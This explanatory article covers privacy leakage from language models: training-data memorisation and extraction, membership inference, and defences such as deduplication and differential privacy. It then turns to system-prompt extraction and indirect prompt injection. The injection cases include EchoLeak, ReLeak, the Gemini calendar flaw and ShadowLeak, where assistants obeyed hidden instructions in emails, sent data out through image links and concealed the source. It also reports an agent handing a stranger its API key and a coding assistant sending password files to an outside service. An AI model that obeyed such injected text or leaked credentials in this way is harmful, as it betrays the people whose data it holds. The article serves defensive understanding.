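Large language models can memorize some passages of their training data even when they show little overfitting on average, meaning that they don't predict training text much better than new text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce hundreds of passages word for word, although its loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text. Many researchers had previously taken such limited overfitting as a sign that large models stored very little of their training data.

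In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured what makes models more likely to repeat their training data. They gave the open GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from that data and checked whether the models produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. Better guessing does not explain the increase, since a GPT-2 model trained on different data completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

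The success rate also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and the models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times. Longer prompts helped too. The largest model completed 33% of passages after seeing 50 tokens and 65% after seeing 450. *Shared Path* (2025) found the same effect of prompt length in multilingual models. The 33% and 65% figures come from a sample that deliberately favoured repeated text. The largest GPT-Neo model had memorised at least 1% of its whole training set, or about 8 gigabytes.

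How well a model memorises repeated text depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the training set. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens after inserting invented biographies and other passages up to 256 times each. The models memorised the same text better when the training set was smaller. They could also forget text that appeared only early in training. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text with more data and placing it early. However, the added data may contain other people's records.

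### Known beginnings, repeated tries

In the standard test for verbatim extraction, a tester gives the model the beginning of a training passage, called the prefix, and checks whether the model continues with the exact text that followed. This test suits a developer who has the training data. An outsider usually doesn't know a prefix and has to search for prompts that make the model output training text.

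Many tests try each prefix once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Commercial endpoints often pick tokens partly at random, so a greedy test can overestimate or underestimate how often they reproduce a passage. If each correct token in a 50-token passage has an 87% chance, greedy decoding produces the passage every time, but random sampling produces it only about 0.1% of the time. In another passage, 49 tokens might be certain, while at the remaining position the correct token has a 40% chance and a wrong one has 45%. Random sampling produces that passage 40% of the time, but greedy decoding never does.

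Probabilistic extraction, which *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) defines formally, replaces the yes-or-no result with the chance of success over several tries. If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the passage with a 0.1% chance, 1,000 tries give

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

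and 3,000 tries give 95%. At the earlier example prices, a try with 50 tokens of input and 50 of output costs 0.06 cents, so 1,000 tries cost 60 cents. On a popular service, honest customers who ask similar questions may make that many tries between them.

Some memorised text is still impractical to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using as a baseline a newer book by the same author that the model could not have seen. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older novel, but an attacker with 100,000 tries per passage could be 95% sure of getting only 12.3% of it word for word. The least likely memorised passages had a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so extracting one at a thousand tries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

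### Generating, ranking and checking

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2 by using it to generate 600,000 pieces of text, some from an empty prompt and some from a few words of web text. They ranked the pieces by how likely each was to be memorised, then checked some of the top-ranked pieces against known text.

Ranking text by the model's own probabilities worked badly, because models also give high probability to a phrase repeated over and over. The team therefore compared the model's score with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. Repetitive text shrinks much more than a news story or a list of contact details. If the model predicts a passage easily but the program cannot compress it much, the model may have memorised it. For one set of generated text, probability alone identified 9 memorised pieces among 100 candidates, and the comparison identified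 59.

The team searched the web for matches, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the original training data. Of 1,800 candidates, 604 were training text. These included 46 with the names of people outside the news and 32 with contact details, half of which belonged to businesses. One random 87-character string appeared in only one document, where it was repeated ten times.

Three years later, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the checking. They compared model output with nine terabytes of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. ChatGPT at first seemed to repeat almost no training data, because its developers had trained it to answer questions instead of continuing documents. When the team asked it to repeat a single word many times, it sometimes stopped behaving like a chatbot and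 began to produce training text.

This attack recovered more than 10,000 passages for $200. The team examined 15,000 outputs produced under attack and found memorised personal information in 16.9% of them, a rate that would greatly overstate the risk from an ordinary answer. The team gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later described two ways of undoing a chatbot's training, which together recovered thousands of examples of training data.

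### Whole books from commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest repeated passages so far, from experiments run in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each of four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for the exact continuation, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. For the other two, the researchers tried randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

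| Model | Altered requests tried | Share of book recovered | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The team counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. They also tried a novel published in July 2025, after the four models were trained, and none of the models could continue even its opening. Together, these checks make it very unlikely that the matches were lucky guesses.

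The table does not rank the models, because the settings differed between them and the figures mostly come from the best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorised more. Most experiments on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less.

These results are weak evidence of how easily private records could be extracted. The team mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised, and popular books appear online in many copies. A model is much less likely to reproduce a letter that appears once in its training data. The four models are also old now, though the method still worked on some of them when the 90-day disclosure period ended in December 2025.

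### Harmless training can make old data easier to extract

Companies often fine-tune a model, or train it further for their own purposes. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested whether fine-tuning can expose personal data from the original training. They trained three models to answer obscure factual questions that involved no personal contact details. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are public.

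The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave the right address for 31 of the 200 people before the training and 74 after it. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, went from 1 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused at least as often as before, and general knowledge scores held up in a smaller model tracked through training. A company that checks only refusals and general knowledge before release would miss the increase in correct addresses.

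The rise may be somewhat smaller in practice, because Zhang and Mireshghallah report results from the point in training when each model recalled the most addresses. The Enron emails are also among the most widely copied collections of private correspondence, so other people's addresses may be harder to extract.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on Haruki Murakami's novels made them reproduce books by other authors. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same effect, but training on simple machine-written stories had little. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), a researcher recalls earlier experiments that recovered pieces of New York Times articles by fine-tuning ChatGPT through its public API. In each case the text came from the model's original training, so a company that fine-tunes a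 model has to test whether it reproduces data the company never supplied.

### Membership inference

Membership inference determines whether a record was in the training data but, unlike extraction, does not recover the record's contents. It can still disclose sensitive information. If a hospital trains a model only on the files of HIV patients, anyone who learns that a man's file was included also learns that he has HIV.

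A common way to test whether a model trained on a particular record is to compare its predictions of that record with a reference model's. If the target model predicts the record unusually well compared with the reference model, it probably trained on it. Researchers score such tests by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training record as more likely to be training data than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

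If all the outside records are newer than the training records, these tests may appear to work when they are only distinguishing old text from new. Wei and colleagues avoided this by choosing at random which passages to insert, so the two groups differed only in whether the model was trained on them.

Successful extraction shows that a record was in the training data, but failing to extract a record does not prove it was absent, because a model can retain traces of it that no prompt will reveal.

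### A real phone number or an invented one

Suppose the insurer's assistant gives a customer the mobile number of a named claims adjuster. An investigator should first check the saved context. If the number is in a retrieved document, the application disclosed it and the model's training is irrelevant.

If the number is not in the context, the model may have memorised it or made it up. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that a model asked to complete a sentence with an email address will almost always write one, whether or not the address exists. In the same study, GPT-J, an open model, produced an average of 374 different addresses from its training data when given a blank email header 5,000 times. Nasr and colleagues found that 85.8% of the ChatGPT outputs that seemed to contain personal information did contain it, so it is risky to dismiss a detail as invented without checking.

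Calling a phone number that a model gives does not show whether the model memorised it, because a memorised number may be out of date and a guessed one may work. The chance of a correct guess depends on how predictable the detail is. Anyone who knows that a company's email addresses follow the pattern firstname.lastname can work out a new employee's address, so Zhang and Mireshghallah removed all such addresses from their test. By contrast, a guess at the last four digits of a phone number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

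The investigator can also ask for the details of invented people. Zhang and Mireshghallah invented 100 Enron employees with unpredictable addresses, and the model they tracked throughout training never produced any of those addresses. If the insurer's model gives the right numbers for real adjusters but never the numbers assigned to invented ones, memorisation is the better explanation. A pattern across many people would be stronger evidence than a single right answer.

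The most direct way to check whether an answer repeats training data is to search that data, which usually only the provider can do. A public copy of the web is a partial substitute. When Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for 494 ChatGPT outputs, they found 150 of them, but their nine-terabyte collection contained only 70. An investigator who finds no match therefore cannot conclude that the model invented the detail.

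Short matches can also occur without memorisation. Cooper and colleagues gave a model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether its next 10 tokens matched the originals. They did for 7.54% of passages from its training data, but also for 1.84% of passages written after training. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

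Some answers mix real and invented information. GPT-2 once wrote about a real murder but named a victim of a different crime as the killer. Each detail came from its training data, but the combination was false and defamatory. Checking each detail separately would make the answer look like an accurate disclosure.

### Removing duplicates

Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so developers remove duplicate text before training. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues in which removing passages repeated word for word cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold.

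The benefit of removing duplicates from training data depends on what the developer removes. Nasr and colleagues tested versions of Pythia, an open model, trained with and without duplicate removal. The smaller model tested produced about 811,000 different memorised passages when duplicates were left in and 838,000 when they were removed. Pythia's developers had removed near-duplicate documents, but a passage quoted in many different documents can remain after that step.

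Small changes also let copies get past deduplication. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted ten copies of 100-token passages into a model's fine-tuning data, then repeated the test after changing four tokens in each of nine copies. Membership inference had an AUC of 0.90 with exact copies and 0.87 with altered ones, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. In the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia, almost 30% of repeated passages also had a near-copy that differed by four tokens or fewer.

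Removing duplicates is still worth doing because it takes few resources and makes training more efficient. But it cannot protect a secret that the model memorises from one document.

### Blocking copied text

A provider can also compare each answer with the training data before sending it, and block any answer that contains a long exact match. This stops the simplest copying, but a paraphrase can disclose the same information. For example, if a training document contains "Maria Lopez tested positive on 3 May", the answer "Maria Lopez's positive test was on 3 May" gives the same facts without a long exact match.

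An attacker can extract more of a book by accepting passages with small differences from the original. In Cooper and colleagues' tests on *The Da Vinci Code*, the share of the book that could be extracted within 100,000 tries rose from 12.3% to 18.7% when they allowed up to five token edits per passage. A filter that blocks only exact copies of whole passages would miss these near-copies.

Filters that match training data more loosely also block more innocent text. Nasr and colleagues found that unrelated news articles could share runs of up to 25 tokens, even after excluding direct quotations. A phone number is much shorter than that, so a minimum match length short enough to catch one would also block ordinary phrases. Providers need a separate check for personal details, but a number's format alone does not show whether it is private.

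Ahmed and colleagues ran into such a filter on Gemini, which sometimes returned an empty response with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. They got past it by changing their settings and request. Filters can also miss information that a model has never repeated verbatim. According to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), the amount of text a model reproduces word for word does not necessarily predict what it will reveal when asked ordinary questions.

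### Removing a record after training

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a particular record. Retraining from scratch without the record achieves this but takes about as much computation as the original training, so researchers look for smaller changes. For example, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) suppresses verbatim recall by removing some attention heads, the parts of a model that relate each token to earlier ones.

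That study counts how many passages a model still reproduces with greedy decoding. A passage could disappear from that count and still have a 0.1% chance of appearing in each randomly sampled answer, which gives an attacker the same 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 tries. Further training might also bring it back. Zhang and Mireshghallah did not test unlearning, but their results show that a model can still store an address it rarely produces.

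A convincing test would therefore include repeated sampling, ordinary questions and a round of harmless fine-tuning. In Wei and colleagues' work, each model trained on the inserted biographies has a twin trained without them, so researchers can check whether an unlearned model behaves like its twin. Commercial providers rarely have such a twin, which makes it hard to prove to someone who requests deletion that the data has gone.

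### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, and let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. With ε = 2, including a record can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. If a model trained without Maria Lopez's record had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing her phone number, adding the record could raise that to at most about seven in a billion, plus δ. Developers usually provide this protection by limiting how much each record can change the parameters during training and adding random noise.

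The guarantee of differential privacy weakens quickly when a record repeats. With ten copies, ε rises from 2 to 20 and the factor of 7.4 rises to about 485 million, which gives practically no protection. Developers therefore need to remove duplicates even if they use differential privacy.

Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, was trained with differential privacy throughout. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that applying differential privacy only to fine-tuning creates a false sense of security, because the model can still reveal its original training data. For example, a bank that privately fine-tunes an ordinary model on its customers' letters protects those letters, but not the people whose details were in the original training data.

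Training a language model with differential privacy lowers the quality of its answers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy. The table gives the average FactScore, the percentage of factual claims in a model's answers that a reference source supports, for the study's three sets of topics.

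| Topic set | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Pretraining | 26.6 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scored 5 to 11 points lower than Gemma 3, and on science it did about as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma used the data mix of the older Gemma 2. The three models compared are also far smaller than those behind commercial assistants, so privacy could lower a large model's scores by a quite different amount.

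Some loss of factual accuracy is hard to avoid because the training procedure treats a fact that appears in only one document much like a private detail. A company that needs exact answers about its customers can avoid this trade-off by keeping their records out of training and retrieving them for each request, as the insurer does. The safety of the records then depends on who has permission to retrieve them.

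## Private documents and instructions disclosed in answers

Retrieving a record for each request keeps it out of the model's parameters but puts it in the context, and a model can repeat anything in its context. This is useful when the user is entitled to see the record, but the application may fetch a document that the user has no right to see. A user may also get the model to repeat the operator's hidden instructions. An attacker's email can make the model send out private data, and a bug in the surrounding software can show one user another's conversation.

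### Why an instruction cannot keep a secret

Suppose the insurer's system prompt contains a discount code meant only for staff, followed by an instruction never to reveal it. The code, the instruction and the customer's question reach the model as one sequence of tokens. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

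Developers train models to give more weight to the system prompt, and this usually works, but it is only a learned tendency. An operating system refuses to open a locked file for a program that lacks permission, whereas no such check prevents a model from revealing any part of its context in an answer.

An instruction changes the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. To simplify, suppose the model can begin its answer in only two ways, by disclosing the code (logit z_d) or by refusing (logit z_r). Then

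Pr(disclose) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(z_r − z_d))

If the two logits are equal, the model discloses the code half the time. If the instruction puts the refusal's logit 5 points ahead, the chance falls to 0.67%. A customer who asks 100 times still has about an even chance of seeing the code at least once, if the tries are independent. The wording of the request also changes the logits. If it cuts the gap from 5 points to 1, the chance of disclosure on each try rises to 27%, with the instruction still in place.

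Some endpoints never pick very unlikely tokens, which can make disclosure impossible in a particular conversation. But nobody can check every conversation an attacker might write.

### Documents the user should not see

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers questions by searching a company's emails, files and chats. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view. But many employees can view far more than anyone intended, for example because someone shared a site with the whole company or nobody has reviewed a group's membership in years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks for companies that introduce Copilot.

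Before these assistants existed, many badly shared files stayed private because they were hard to find. An employee with permission to open the redundancy plan would first have had to find it among thousands of other documents. An assistant can find it when the employee asks an innocent question about next year's goals. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that the company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it, but he gave no count.

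The insurer can prevent the simplest version of this by running the search with the customer's own permissions. Its index stores each passage with a list of the accounts that may read it, and the search skips any passage whose list doesn't include hers. The server could instead take the five best matches and then drop those she may not read, which is just as safe, but if four of the five belong to other people, the model has only one passage to work from. It is not safe to give the model all five with a note about which to use.

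The permissions also have to be current. If the index copies them once a night, an employee who loses access to a folder in the morning can still get answers from its documents until the next copy.

Companies can also bar Copilot from material that the user is allowed to read. They label an email as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy, which is supposed to keep labelled content away from the assistant. In early 2026, a fault in Copilot Chat let it summarise confidential emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders despite such a policy. According to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, the problem had existed since at least 21 January, and Microsoft first logged it on 3 February. Microsoft found an error in its code and began to deploy a fix within three hours. On 19 February, the fix had still not reached the last affected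 customers.

Microsoft said that the user had written the emails. "This did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see," it added. If so, a control had failed, but sensitive information had not necessarily been disclosed. The failure still mattered to companies that had used the label to keep certain text out of AI systems. An employee might also forward a summary without realising that it drew on a confidential draft. The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations, and Microsoft did not answer directly.

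### Asking for the instructions

Users have been extracting system prompts since the first popular chatbots. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two cases from 2023, in which users obtained the instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat, including its secret codename, "Sydney", and those of Snapchat's My AI. The paper also describes tests by the security company Swept AI, which found working agents that would list every tool they could call and then demonstrate the calls.

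*Just Ask* (2026) describes an AI agent that tries different ways of extracting a system prompt. The researchers tested it on five assistants in public use, most of them coding tools, and scored each result by how closely its meaning matched the real prompt, with 1 as the highest score. The agent averaged 0.703, while three older methods averaged 0.606, 0.503 and 0.420. Letting the agent also use the best of the older methods raised its average to 0.724.

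A loose paraphrase can score well, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that the agent recovered 70% of the words. The scores are easiest to trust for the two assistants whose system prompts are in their public source code. The agent scored 0.872 on one of these, Google's Gemini CLI. For a closed product, an outsider has to consider whether the model made up plausible instructions. Getting the same unusual wording in several separate conversations is good evidence that the text is real.

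Recent tests have produced different results on how much an instruction to keep the prompt secret helps. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that adding such an instruction made every attack it tested much weaker, especially at recovering the core of the prompt. In *Just Ask*, a defence written with knowledge of the attacks reduced extraction quality by only 18.4%, which would lower a score from 0.80 to 0.65.

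The two studies used different attacks and measures, so their results are not strictly comparable. The first also probably overstates the protection, because none of its attacks was designed to get around a defence, whereas a real attacker who meets a refusal will try something else. Operators may as well include such an instruction, since it takes almost no effort to add and will stop casually curious users, but they should expect a persistent user to get past it.

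*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) assumes that the model may leak its system prompt. Its system, AdvGuard, examines a user's queries before they reach the model and blocks those that look like attempts to extract the prompt. AdvGuard does not check the model's answers, so it cannot detect whether an attempt has already succeeded. It also does not cover instructions that arrive in retrieved documents.

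### Asking for the document store

Users can extract retrieved documents in much the same way. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 customised versions of ChatGPT whose builders had supplied their own files. Every one disclosed text from those files within two queries.

With 100 queries, they then recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book word for word, and 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection. The 3% was more text, about 47,000 words compared with 32,000, and was a smaller share mainly because the collection was larger. At roughly 470 words a query, copying the whole collection would take at least 3,300 queries, and more if the answers began to overlap.

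Permission checks do not solve this problem if every user is allowed to consult the file. A publisher might want readers to ask questions about a textbook without being able to download it. The model needs the relevant passages to answer, so a reader who asks enough questions can collect most of the book. The publisher can slow this down by retrieving shorter passages and limiting how many questions each account may ask.

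### Instructions that arrive in a document

In both kinds of extraction above, the person asking receives the text. Indirect prompt injection lets an attacker obtain data from an assistant they cannot use. The attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or shared file and waits for somebody else's assistant to retrieve it.

Willison says this kind of theft is possible when an assistant has access to private data, processes text that an attacker can control, and can communicate with the outside world. An assistant that reads email commonly meets all three conditions.

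Security engineers call a similar problem the "confused deputy", in which someone without authority tricks a program into using its own authority on their behalf. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) classes prompt injection as a problem of this kind. An attacker who isn't allowed to open the victim's files gets the assistant, which is allowed, to open them.

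### EchoLeak

The best documented example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, discovered it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the team's working demonstration in detail.

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email from outside the company. Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop injected instructions from reaching the model. The researchers got past it by writing the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient, with no mention of AI.

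The email took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved it. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many common workplace subjects. This kind of search engine splits long documents into passages and compares each with the question, so every section gave the email another chance to match.

Copilot now had the attacker's text in the same context as the employee's material, which could include the conversation so far and any internal emails or files that the search had returned. In that text, the attacker instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because an outsider's untrusted text directed the model to use the company's trusted internal data.

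A web address of 2,000 characters can hold about 300 words, enough for several passwords or a summary of a contract. Whoever runs the server at that address can read the text in its log of incoming requests.

The researchers still needed a way to send the data out. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but missed links written in a less common format. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, because browsers fetch images automatically, without the employee clicking anything. The Copilot page allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request. The browser therefore contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker.

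The email also told its reader not to mention it, and Copilot did not cite it as a source. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

EchoLeak is usually called a "zero-click" attack, meaning that the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, though they did have to use Copilot. The attack could take only what was in the context for that conversation, not everything in the company's files.

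Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and customers did not have to install anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, its changes included removing the links and images that had got through. It also reportedly gave companies an option to keep outside emails away from Copilot in some settings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores assume that the attacker needs no account and that the victim takes no action.

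SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks. The absence of complaints is weak evidence for this, since victims would have been unlikely to notice an attack. Microsoft's statement is better evidence because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service and may have left records there. But Microsoft has not published its search, so outsiders cannot verify the statement.

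### ReLeak and other ways out

On 3 December 2026 the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, announced three more ways to steal data from Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, each starts with an email that the victim need not open. The team used AI agents to write and test the malicious instructions, which Microsoft's injection classifier failed to stop. The table uses details from Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

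| Identifier | How the data left | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-78501 | Code that Copilot ran got around the limits on its network access | 17 September 2026 |
| CVE-2026-124132 | Copilot created a document containing a web address, which Microsoft's background systems then opened | 11 November 2026 |
| CVE-2026-124115 | Copilot put the data in an image address, which Microsoft's search engine Bing then fetched | 15 November 2026 |

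The Bing route closely resembles the Teams route in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025. A browser that allows only approved addresses offers no protection if an approved service forwards the request to a third party. In the other two cases, the data left from Microsoft's own systems, so rules in the victim's browser had no effect.

*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". The hackers were Cato's researchers, and Cato knows of no affected customers. The researchers also did not show all three routes working together. They complain that Microsoft has made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in making this complaint because it sells protection against such attacks, but its demonstrations support it. Microsoft had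 blocked the ways EchoLeak sent data out, but the model still followed instructions in a stranger's email.

An assistant can leak private data without using a link or an image. In January 2026, researchers at Miggo Security disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant that exposed data through calendar events. The attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim later asked about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of the private ones into a new calendar event and gave the victim a harmless reply. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that the attacker could see the new event under many companies' calendar settings. Google has since fixed the flaw.

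Another attack, ShadowLeak, used ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can search a user's Gmail and browse the web. Invisible text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their text. The agent runs on OpenAI's machines, so the victim's employer might see no trace of the request on its own network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a 100% success rate in the researchers' repeated tests, but these covered only one carefully prepared attack on one version of the product.

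Some attacks still require the victim to act. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a theft from Copilot that required one click on a link. The link led to a real Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious websites were unlikely to stop it, according to The Next Web. The link contained the instructions, and the attack combined them with two conventional web security flaws.

### Another user's conversation

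A fault in the software around a model can also disclose private data, even when the model makes no mistake. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. In its account of the outage, OpenAI traced the problem to an open-source library that connected its servers to a cache, a store of recently used data.

The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache, and each connection returned replies in the order of the requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed on the connection and went to the next request, which could be from a different user. Usually the reply was of the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes it matched the type the server expected, and the server accepted it. A change OpenAI made that morning greatly increased the number of cancelled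 requests.

The same fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. The details included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

Applications built on a model can create a similar problem more simply. To save money, the insurer might store answers and reuse them when somebody asks the same question. That works for "What does flood insurance cover?", but if two customers ask "When does my policy expire?", the second may receive the first one's date. To prevent this, the cache has to store each personal answer under the customer's identity as well as the question. Looking for malicious prompts would not help, because both customers asked ordinary questions.

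### Which controls hold

The table compares the main controls, along with the instruction that many operators rely on.

| Control | User asks for a forbidden document | User asks for the system prompt | Attacker's email tries to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check before retrieval | Prevents disclosure if the permissions are right | No effect | Limits the loss to what the victim may read |
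| Keeping credentials out of the context | Protects only the credentials | Protects only the credentials | Protects only the credentials |
| Separating trusted from untrusted text | No effect | Little effect | Prevents it if the separation is complete |
| Blocking outbound links and images | No effect | No effect | Closes only the exits it covers |
| Telling the model not to disclose | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely |

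Permission checks and keeping credentials out of the context give firmer guarantees because they act before the model runs. Suppose the server never retrieves a stranger's claim file. The context is then the same whatever the file contains, so for any two versions of the file, A and B,

Pr(answer | context, file A) = Pr(answer | context, file B)

If a file is not in the model's context, the answer cannot reveal its contents, however the customer words the question, unless the model memorised them in training. If the file contains a random six-digit code, for example, the model has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. Instructing the model not to disclose the file leaves the file in the context, so the answer can still depend on it.

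The insurer can also test a permission check with ordinary software that logs in as one customer, requests another's file and inspects what the server retrieved. A few hundred such tests can cover every type of account and document, but no amount of testing can cover every way of getting a model to ignore an instruction.

The guarantee depends on the permissions being correct and applying on every route to the data. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an employee whose AI assistant could not reach the company's internal documentation through its official connection. The employee asked whether creating an API key would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. A check in the documentation system itself would have applied to both routes.

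A permission check also cannot stop an attack like EchoLeak, in which Copilot took only data that the employee was allowed to read, then sent it to someone who wasn't allowed to read it. The check can still reduce the damage, because the fewer files an employee can read, the fewer an attack can expose.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

An agent can use a password without having it in its context. To get a claim record, the insurer's model writes a request that names the tool and the claim number. The server checks that the customer may see the claim, adds the database password, runs the query and returns only the record. Users therefore can't get the password by questioning the model. METR's agent, by contrast, gave its API key to a stranger.

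Coding assistants often disclose sensitive content in the other direction, by sending it to an outside AI service. The security company NordLayer found one such case with its own monitoring product. An engineer had asked an assistant to review some code, and the project's instructions directed the assistant to a file for one access token. The file also held production passwords and credentials for the personnel system. The assistant opened the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time.

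When the assistant later worked on a copy of the project without that file, it collected all the computer's environment variables instead, which included more passwords. No attacker was involved, and the engineer had asked for nothing unusual. A separate file with only that token would have prevented most of the exposure, and a tool that supplied the token itself would have prevented all of it.

An injected instruction can still make the agent misuse a tool after the password that unlocks it has been removed from the context, for example by requesting claim records. The server therefore has to check each request as if the attacker had written it.

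### Separating outside text

One way to separate trusted from untrusted text is to put labels around any outside text and tell the model not to follow instructions between them. Reddy and Gujral recommend this as one of several measures against attacks like EchoLeak. However, the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they enclose, so they are still an instruction to the model and have the same weakness.

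Complete separation means outside text and private data never enter the same context. An assistant that searches internal files but cannot retrieve outside email would not have been vulnerable to EchoLeak, because the attacker's message could not have reached it. Separation removes one of Willison's three conditions and does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

It also removes much of what people want from an assistant. A claims handler, for example, may need to compare a customer's email with the policy and the notes from an earlier claim. The insurer could have one process extract a few fixed fields from the email, such as the policy number and the date of the damage, and pass only those to the assistant that has access to private files. The server can check that the date field contains a date, but an attacker would put the instructions in a free-text description of the damage,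 which the server cannot check in the same way.

### Closing the exits

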